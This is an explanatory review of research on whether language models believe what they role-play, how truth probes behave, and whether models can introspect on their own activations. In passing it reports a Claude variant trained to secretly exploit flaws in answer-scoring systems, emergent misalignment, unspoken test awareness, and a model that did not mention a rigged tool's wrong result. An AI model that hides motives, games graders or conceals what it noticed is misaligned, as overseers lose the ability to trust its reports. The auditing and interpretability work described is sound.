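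The researchers got the model to play the characters in four ways. A system prompt described the character's era, style and limits of knowledge. In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without stating who the character was. Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Character training followed the method of *Open Character Training* (2025), in which researchers write a short "constitution" for the character, train the model to prefer answers that fit the constitution, and then train the model on self-descriptions written in character.

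For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After training on bad medical advice, their version of Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, up from zero.

With a system prompt, Llama answered every question about its identity in character. It did so 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning, but only 50.4% of the time when given all 32 in-context examples.

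To measure what the models represented as true, the team trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from existing datasets. They rescaled its raw score $s$ so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1:

$$c = \frac{s-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

If false statements average −2 and true ones average 2, a statement about the aether with a raw score of −1 has a rescaled score of 0.25. If role-play raises the raw score to −0.8, the rescaled score rises by 0.05 to 0.30.

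The behavioural tests came from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which measured "belief depth", or how deeply a model adopts a false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It tested whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it as it represents real knowledge. In Sturgeon and colleagues' version of the challenge, the conversation began with a false claim from the model, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the first defended the claim. Sturgeon and colleagues also asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim, such as whether light could cross a space with no aether, and checked whether it reasoned from the claim.

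The results for Llama were:

| Training | Probe shift | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 (layer 30), +0.201 (layer 56) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 (layer 56) | 56% | 82% |

Models defended even fewer claims when given system prompts or in-context examples than they did after fine-tuning. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuning produced a probe shift of +0.04, and the model defended 17.3% of the claims. Character training produced a shift of +0.089, and the model defended 41.6%.

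The fine-tuned Llama usually withdrew the falsehoods when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 64.9% of statements that were both true and accepted in the character's time, so it wasn't just agreeing with the user. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but has little effect on what it represents as true.

### Why protected falsehoods still score as false

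The study also reports that all four methods "protected" the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones, which seems to conflict with a shift of only +0.05. The raw probe scores from Llama's layer 30 help explain this by showing how much the scores for each kind of statement changed from the model's ordinary condition.

| Kind of statement | System prompt | 32 examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
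| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Rejected falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| Truths known at the time | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Simple timeless truths | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |

Every score fell, so none of the falsehoods Darwin believed moved towards true, but their scores fell least. With a system prompt, they fell by 0.97 less than the scores of falsehoods he rejected, and this difference measures how much belief protected a score. The general fall probably reflects the role-play context, because even simple truths scored much lower, and Darwin would have had no reason to doubt those.

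These layer 30 scores deserve caution because the probe was trained on plain text and, at this layer in Llama, could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones once they appeared in a chat format. The probe did work at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92, and the protection appeared there too. Qwen also showed the general fall in scores when given in-context examples, at a layer where the probe's AUC was 0.99.

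The protection for fine-tuning nevertheless depends on the scoring method. At layer 56 it was +0.93, apparently in the probe's raw units. It disappeared when the researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and used the scale from 0 to 1, where the difference was −0.029.

On Llama, only part of the protection comes from the particular character. At layer 30, 32 facts about a character's life produced a protection of +0.88, while facts from other characters' lives produced +0.67 and encyclopedia facts produced about +0.33. Much of the effect may therefore come from the historical setting or a longer context. On Qwen, however, only facts about the right character protected its believed falsehoods.

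### Why character training resembles emergent misalignment

Character training made Llama defend about as many claims as emergent misalignment did. The probe figures for the two are not directly comparable, even though the shift looks smaller for character training. The character-training figures are the difference between the shift on believed falsehoods and the shift on rejected ones, while the +0.28 for emergent misalignment is the average shift on statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them.

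The behavioural rates for emergent misalignment cover a much wider range of statements, pooling 13 categories that include ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The probe shift averages only about +0.11 over all 13 categories. For ordinary factual falsehoods it is +0.01, yet the misaligned model often defended those as well, so the behaviour can't depend entirely on the probe shift. The large difference between the two kinds of training mostly disappears when both measures cover the same statements.

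After character training, Llama defended 62% of the falsehoods its character would believe but only 13.5% of those the character would reject. This difference could come from a change in what the model represents as true, but a good actor playing Darwin would also defend the aether and reject claims Darwin knew to be false. Character training explicitly teaches the model to prefer answers that fit the character, so it may learn to stay in character under pressure without adopting the beliefs. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that existing tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief.

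A probe shift can also occur with almost no change in behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, to match the amount of training used for emergent misalignment. The probe shift for falsehoods she believed was +0.17, but the model defended only 3.3% of them. The misaligned model had a shift of +0.44 and defended 45.8%. So the amount of training doesn't explain why emergent misalignment produces more commitment than ordinary role-play, though this control did not include the full character-training method.

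### What a truth probe tracks

These comparisons assume that the probe measures truth. It could instead measure how plausible a statement is, or how likely the text is given the words before it. A statement about the aether is more likely to appear in a conversation with Darwin than in one with a modern physicist.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain the results of earlier truth probes by Marks and Tegmark, whose datasets Sturgeon and colleagues used. On most of the datasets, a classifier given only the words did little better than guessing. Probes trained on number comparisons also judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the classifier, which is hard to explain by wording. But probes trained on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, with 7% accuracy in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55%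 in one with 70 billion.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's score for a statement also depends on the sentences placed before it. Relevant sentences changed the score, as they should, but so did unrelated sentences and strings of random characters. When the researchers moved a premise's activation along the truth direction, the score of a related conclusion changed. The model therefore seems to use this direction in drawing inferences, but the direction may track what follows from the context as well as what is true in the world.

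This would explain why Slocum and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of the role-play study. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in a system prompt, a truth probe usually scored it as true and the real fact as false. Yet the model often abandoned the false fact when told to question its beliefs or when another model argued with it. Each of their prompts was the most convincing of 20 attempts to persuade the model of that false fact, whereas a prompt describing Darwin contains no argument for any claim. Asserting a claim in the context may change the probe's score more than introducing a person who would believe it.

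The probe may also follow the answer the model is about to give. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that probes could find the correct answer when a supposed physician's wrong hint left the model's answer unchanged, but not when the hint changed it. The hint may have erased the knowledge, or a probe trained on questions the model answers correctly may have learned to predict the model's output, as Mallen and colleagues' probes sometimes did in later layers. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly found that a truth probe's readings in Qwen2.5-7B changed with the answer the model kept after a user's second message.

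Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether their probe only measured what the character would say. They trained another probe to separate believed from rejected falsehoods, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A model can therefore encode what people of an era believed separately from what is true, much as it can encode a user's expertise without changing its own knowledge. The second probe may partly have learned differences in style, but the result makes it less likely that the truth probe measured the character's opinions.

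The truth probe's scores were also somewhat related to behaviour. A fine-tuned model had about a 27% chance of defending a falsehood it believed when the probe score was one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% when it was one standard deviation below. The relation persisted when the researchers instead used how much training had changed each score, which makes it less likely that it arose only because plausible statements score higher and are easier to defend.

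### What happens when the probe is retrained

Each time Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the truth probe for a fine-tuned model, they reset the scale so that false statements again averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. This keeps the probe usable, but it can hide part of what fine-tuning changed.

Suppose false statements originally score −2 on average and true ones score 2, so the aether statement, which scores −1, has a value of 0.25. Fine-tuning then raises the score of every false statement by 1 and leaves the true ones unchanged, so the aether statement now scores 0. On the original scale its value is 0.50, a shift of +0.25. On the new scale, where false statements average −1, its value is 0.33, a shift of only +0.08. The original scale measures all of the statement's movement, while the new scale mostly measures its movement relative to other false statements.

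Using the original probe instead of a retrained one increased the measured effect of emergent misalignment but reduced that of character training. For statements denying atrocities, the shift after emergent misalignment was +0.29 with a retrained probe and +0.48 with the original probe and scale. For character training, the protection at layer 56 was +0.201 with retrained probes and +0.04 with the original one. The effect of emergent misalignment was therefore larger in both cases, by a factor of about 1.4 with retrained probes and about 12 with the original.

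Sturgeon and colleagues then kept the original direction for character training and reset only the scale, which raised the protection from +0.04 to +0.39. They take this as evidence that the model's represented truth moved along the original direction. However, if nothing else differed, a nearly tenfold increase means that the average distance between true and false statements along that direction had shrunk to about a tenth of its former size, so the new scale would greatly magnify a small difference. A further check supports their interpretation more directly. Removing the direction that separates believed from rejected falsehoods left 61% of the protection measured with retrained probes.

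The change in the truth direction is less specific to emergent misalignment than the paper suggests. The paper reports a cosine of 0.58 between the old and new directions after emergent misalignment and 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning, and suggests that only emergent misalignment reshapes the model's worldview. But the 0.58 comes from layer 56 and the 0.97 from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, so character training turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did.

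### Misalignment when the true fact survives

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) complicate the idea that emergent misalignment means a change of beliefs. In *Knowingly Wrong*, they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics training answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

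Measures of the model's beliefs disagreed after it was trained on wrong answers. When it answered freely, it gave wrong answers like those in its training. On multiple-choice questions, it still gave the true answers a higher probability. A truth probe's results fell in between, because the probe became worse at distinguishing true answers from the kind of wrong answers the model had learned.

The team also trained models on false versions of 12 recent news events. All the models asserted the falsehood, but those whose activations still favoured the true version were more misaligned (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). For 11 of the 12 events, telling the model to assert the falsehood caused more misalignment than describing a coherent world in which it was true.

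Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models represented falsehoods about atrocities as more true, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' most misaligned models retained the truth. The results are compatible because they concern different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the facts they had trained the model to contradict, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured claims far removed from the medical advice used in training. A model could keep the original fact and still shift on other subjects. Testing both kinds of statement in the same models would show whether this happens.

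A false belief may depend on which character the model is playing. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that "Qwen3" believes a falsehood. The model acted as if it believed the falsehood only when a system prompt called it Qwen3.

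## Self-reports checked against internal states

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to TechSpot, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One added rough values to get about 92, while the other added the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when someone asked the model for its method, it described the one taught in schools. The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes the start of its answer, in which it adds the ones and carries the 1.

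Claude can describe the schoolbook method, so it must encode it in some form, but the traced calculation used a different method. The description is what most people would write if asked how they add. Anthropic points out that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. Testing such a report requires independent knowledge of the internal state.

### Injecting a concept

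Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a self-report as introspection only if it meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is correct. Claude's account of its addition fails here.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
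3. **Internality.** The influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread, and concludes that bread is on its mind, fails this test.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers internally that it is in the state, instead of merely expressing it. Suppose a researcher stimulates units that push the model to say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love". The last word may be nothing more than the push.

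Lindsey injected known internal states into Claude and checked whether Claude could report them. To get a direction for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's residual stream just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the bread direction to the residual stream, as in ordinary steering, from just before this question until the end of the answer.

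A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have identified the concept from its own words. At the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials.

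These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose Claude says yes on exactly 20% of injection trials. The chance of an injection is 50% before it answers and still 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 44% after a "no". After a "yes", an injection is almost certain if false alarms never happen. A hundred trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but at that rate the chance after a "yes" would still be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.03) = 87%.

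To check whether the injection simply made Claude more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. The injection might also have made Claude more likely to talk about an injected concept such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that Claude could name any concept after a "no", and Claude still detected 18% of injections.

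This evidence supports only Claude's detection of an injection and its naming of the concept. When Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters, Claude correctly related it to shouting but also called it "overly intense", which may be embellishment. Claude also reported injections on 9 of 100 trials with strong random directions, which stand for no known concept. The words it gave for these directions had no discernible pattern and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

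In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind on reading a short sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting "bread" after the answer had no similar effect, so Claude seems to have based its judgment on activations computed before the word appeared. The judgment was still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied the word.

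Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best in these tests, but Opus 4.1 is now more than a year old. Among the other models, success didn't closely follow general ability, so it is hard to predict how today's strongest models would do. Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, and the follow-up studies below used smaller models with public weights.

### What the input alone can explain

If a prompt asks a model to play a struggling student and the model says it doesn't know something, the prompt alone can explain that claim. A self-report shows privileged access only if it depends on something in the model's internal states that the input doesn't reveal.

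Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and what they call second-order computation. The report has to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". It is not enough for the report to depend on the network's activations, because every output does, including a judgement of whether a film review is positive, which nobody considers introspection.

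They first re-examined a test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which researchers divide sentences into two groups by their position along a direction in a model's activations. The researchers show the model examples labelled by group, then ask it to label new sentences. Each sentence describes an action that may or may not be an ethical violation, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". A model that labels new sentences correctly seems able to detect where its own activations lie.

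However, the model may only have learned that one group contains the violations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find the direction, which made the direction arbitrary, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. They also tested directions found without labels, along which the activations vary most. For these, a classifier that saw only the word vectors from before the first layer did as well as the model or better.

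The classifier shows that the input was enough to do the task, but not that the model relied on it. The shuffled labels are also a demanding test, because a model might have access to its meaningful states and still fail on an arbitrary direction. People can often tell whether they are cold, but presumably not whether some arbitrary sum over their neurons is high.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicting beliefs. For example, a prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the model's layers favoured Paris and Rome, sorted each strength into one of three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that received only two names, with no information about any conflict. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

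| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, known answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, known answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up on how common each name is, because models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. The comparison may be slightly uneven, since the model saw 30 labelled examples while the classifiers drew their training examples from half of a set of 900. But the result removes the reason for thinking that the model had introspected.

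Concept injection avoids this objection because the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so the trials could not show which of the two the model detected. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activations.

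Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Claude's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", but both also labeled gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the text, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Claude's pattern with two answers and also failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, so it had no detection ability to explain.

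The experiment shows that these models can't identify where a disturbance came from. It is weaker evidence about whether they can identify what state they are in. A prompt that insists on an obsession with bread presumably makes the model represent bread more strongly, so "an unusual thought about bread" would describe that state correctly. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the content of its states without identifying their origin, and they conclude only that success in the two-answer test doesn't establish introspection.

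They also describe Lederman and Mahowald's (2026) finding that models detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Lindsey had already considered naming the concept less remarkable than detecting the injection, since steered models tend to talk about whatever the steering promotes.

### How the report of an injection arises

A mechanism can help decide between these interpretations. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a mechanism in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". Only the first token counted, so the answer couldn't depend on text the model had already written.

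The models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials, far less often than Claude did. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general.

An attention step consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each choose which tokens to read from. Zou and colleagues found two groups of heads behind the answers:

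- **Gate heads** influence whether the model reports a position at all. The researchers used sets of 32 in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all the heads.
- **Router heads** influence which position the model reports. There were only one or two in each model, in a later layer.

To separate the two roles, the researchers copied outputs between runs. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position (for example, word 3) and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another (for example, word 7), then inserted both into a run without an injection. The models named the router heads' position on about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads' outputs still carried a position.

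The size of the changes that the injections caused explained little about which concepts the models located well. The main changes in the gate heads' inputs were only about 1.1 to 1.2 times larger for well-located concepts, but the heads' queries, which determine what a head reads, picked up those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times more strongly. A model may therefore fail to report a large change because its gate heads' queries pick it up only weakly.

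Two of the controls bear on the critique by Singh and colleagues, who imagined a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too long. Such a rule would detect injections without any self-monitoring. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same length as the concepts, the models' accuracy fell below 10%, so the models weren't detecting length alone. The researchers also wrote the concept's name into the list instead of injecting it, and accuracy stayed low. So in this task, the models didn't report a change in the text as an injection. However, an extra word in a list is much less strange than a statement that the model is obsessed.

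Zou and colleagues treat anomaly detection as compatible with introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct expression of the change. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own representations, and gate heads might only detect certain odd patterns. The circuit explains how the model produces the report, but the two sides could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

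According to Zou and colleagues' summary, Macar and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in which the model denies an injection by default. Features that carry evidence of an injection suppress later features that would otherwise produce the denial. Lindsey also recalls a case in which the mechanism that decides whether a model knows about someone seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. If so, a model could deny knowing something that its activations encode, or claim to know something that it can't retrieve.

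### Preferences that a model acts on before it can report them

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a model's reports about something it had learned, rather than about an artificial event such as an injection. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden weights between −100 and 100 for five product attributes.

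In an example with two attributes, Gregor Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and size a weight of 50. A washing machine with noise 0.2 and size 0.4, on scales from 0 to 1, scores −20 + 20 = 0. One with noise 0.6 and size 0.8 scores −60 + 40 = −20, so he prefers the quieter machine. During training, the model saw only such choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work out the answer from common sense.

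| Training step | Correlation of choices with the hidden weights | Correlation of reports with the weights behind the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model had learned the preferences and used them, but its reports hardly reflected them. After 3,000 steps, it reported them well without being trained to. A self-report can therefore miss content that the network encodes and uses.

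Atkinson and colleagues think the preferences had to move to earlier layers before the model could report them. When they switched off the newly trained weights layer by layer, the later version of the model lost its preferences 5 to 6 layers earlier than the other version. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which normally failed to report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

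The researchers also looked for a way to recognise a grounded report without reading it. They trained both versions of the large model on new characters, one at a time, and estimated how much each newly trained weight contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. In the inaccurate models, the most important layer was 38 of 64 for the reports and 49 for the choices. A report can't draw on information that the network adds only after the layers that produce the report have run.

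The method separates accurate models from inaccurate ones as groups, but the groups' scores are too similar to judge a single model. All the accurate models also started from the version with 3,000 steps of training and all the inaccurate ones from the version with 1,000, so longer training might explain some of the difference in overlap. A model with little overlap might also report its preferences accurately by accident, through a process unrelated to its choices.

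### Ratings of feelings

Developers and researchers also ask models to rate how they feel. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probe readings in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9.

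They built the happiness probe from answers the model wrote when told to be happy and when told to be sad, and they built the other three probes the same way. Steering along each probe's direction changed the model's writing as expected, according to a second model used as a judge.

If the ratings and the probe scores measured the same states, they should rise and fall together. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus went up on average, while the probe scores went down. Martorell and Bianchi then compared the two within turns, for all 32 combinations of model and state.

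| | Probe read during the last answer, before the question | Probe read after the question, as the rating begins |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a significant positive association | 13 | 19 |
| Variation in the rating that the probe explains in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

As a simple correlation, this is a rise from roughly 0.14 to 0.37. The rating question also shifted the probe's score by about 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point after an ordinary user message. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking about a state disturbs it.

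The disturbance may have little to do with emotion, since a question about the length of the last answer shifted the scores just as much. Asking a question also leaves the activations for the earlier conversation unchanged, because these models compute each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. The model could still use those earlier activations when choosing a rating, but Martorell and Bianchi tested for this and found no strong evidence that it does.

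The ratings depend on the activations. Steering along the probe for a state moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the ratings often followed the wrong state. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 combinations. In LLaMA 8B, for example, the rating of wellbeing had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing. Models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of the user almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings didn't follow the earlier state any more closely than those of smaller models.

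Less evidence is available for newer and larger systems. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also compared ratings of sentiment with emotion probes. Martorell and Bianchi describe the correlations as moderate at most and note that the probes were read only after the question.

Examples in the prompt can also change what a model reports. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered the activations of three open models and asked for reports about affect-like states. When the prompt contained demonstrations from a different intervention, the reports moved toward the answers in those demonstrations, although the actual intervention stayed the same. Tying the question explicitly to the intervention reduced the effect. A high score on a self-report test may therefore depend on helpful examples in the prompt.

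Even if a future model's ratings matched the probes perfectly, that wouldn't show that either measures experience. The probes learned to tell cheerful writing from sad writing, and Martorell and Bianchi cite evidence that emotion probes respond to the feelings of any character in a text. A model can also produce a fitting rating by predicting what a cheerful assistant would answer. Both the probe readings and the ratings will therefore be higher in a pleasant conversation than in a gloomy one, whether or not the model experiences anything.

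Disagreement would be equally inconclusive, since the probe, the rating or both could be wrong. To validate either as a measure of experience, researchers would need a third measure they already trusted, and for people that measure is largely self-reports. Agreement can support the more modest conclusion that a report follows a represented state, if the report is specific to that state and changes when researchers change the state. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether the models have experiences. Lindsey writes that the injection results might be evidence that information is available for reasoning and report, but do not bear on subjective experience.

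### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can train another model to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In the published systems, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

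In a case similar to the addition at the start of this section, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces the influence of features through the network, supported this account.

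The team also edited a description to change what Claude wrote. Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match. They converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. About half the time, the new line ended with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

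Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model doesn't mention. In 10 of 16 standard tests, more than 5% of Claude's transcripts contained an activation whose description referred to a test or evaluation. In 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the tasks to look more realistic tended to make such descriptions rarer, as expected if the descriptions reflect what Claude represents. But in one test where Claude often wrote that it suspected a test, the descriptions missed much of this suspicion, partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

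The descriptions also contain many false statements. The verbalizer invented lines that were not in the prompt, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Its general themes were more reliable than its details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they cannot check claims about what Claude was thinking in the same way.

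*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods of translation, Patchscopes and LIT. In a common benchmark, the translator uses activations to answer questions, such as naming a country's currency from the activations that the country's name produces. Averaged over six kinds of question, LIT answered 64% correctly with Llama and 61% with Ministral. The same models answered 64% and 68% correctly when they read the text and saw no activations. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the model under study.

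Li and colleagues then taught one model facts about invented people and had a translator that had not been taught those facts read its activations. The table shows how often LIT named a person's country of origin correctly, and how often an untrained model did so from the text alone.

| What the studied model had learned | LIT | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 72% | 36% |
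| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
| Invented countries | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when it could have guessed the country from the name. On the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the studied model had learned.

In a further test, the translator knew invented facts that the studied model had never seen. LIT still gave those facts 27% of the time on average, about as often as when both models knew them (24%), so the translator was evidently drawing on its own memory. Part of the problem may be that the activations were hard to read by any method, since a linear probe also got only 25% right when both models knew the facts.

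Natural language autoencoders differ from these methods because their training rewards descriptions that carry enough information to rebuild the activation. But they start as copies of the studied model, so they share its knowledge. In one notable experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. Automated investigators equipped with an autoencoder discovered this motive without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer inherited knowledge of the study from the model it copied, so it might have recognised a slight hint in the activation and supplied the rest. The activation seems to have contributed something, because descriptions from autoencoders trained on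 a later layer didn't include the flawed scoring systems.

An auditor looking for a hidden motive can follow up such a lead regardless of which model supplied it. The source matters more when comparing an expert with a novice. If a model playing a schoolchild reads about a tree with needles and cones, and the translation of its activations mentions a pine, the translator may have recovered only "needles" and "cones" and inferred "pine" on its own. Changing "pine" to "oak" in the description and steering the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment, would show whether the schoolchild's answers respond to that content. However, like other steering, the edit could introduce content that the model had not represented.
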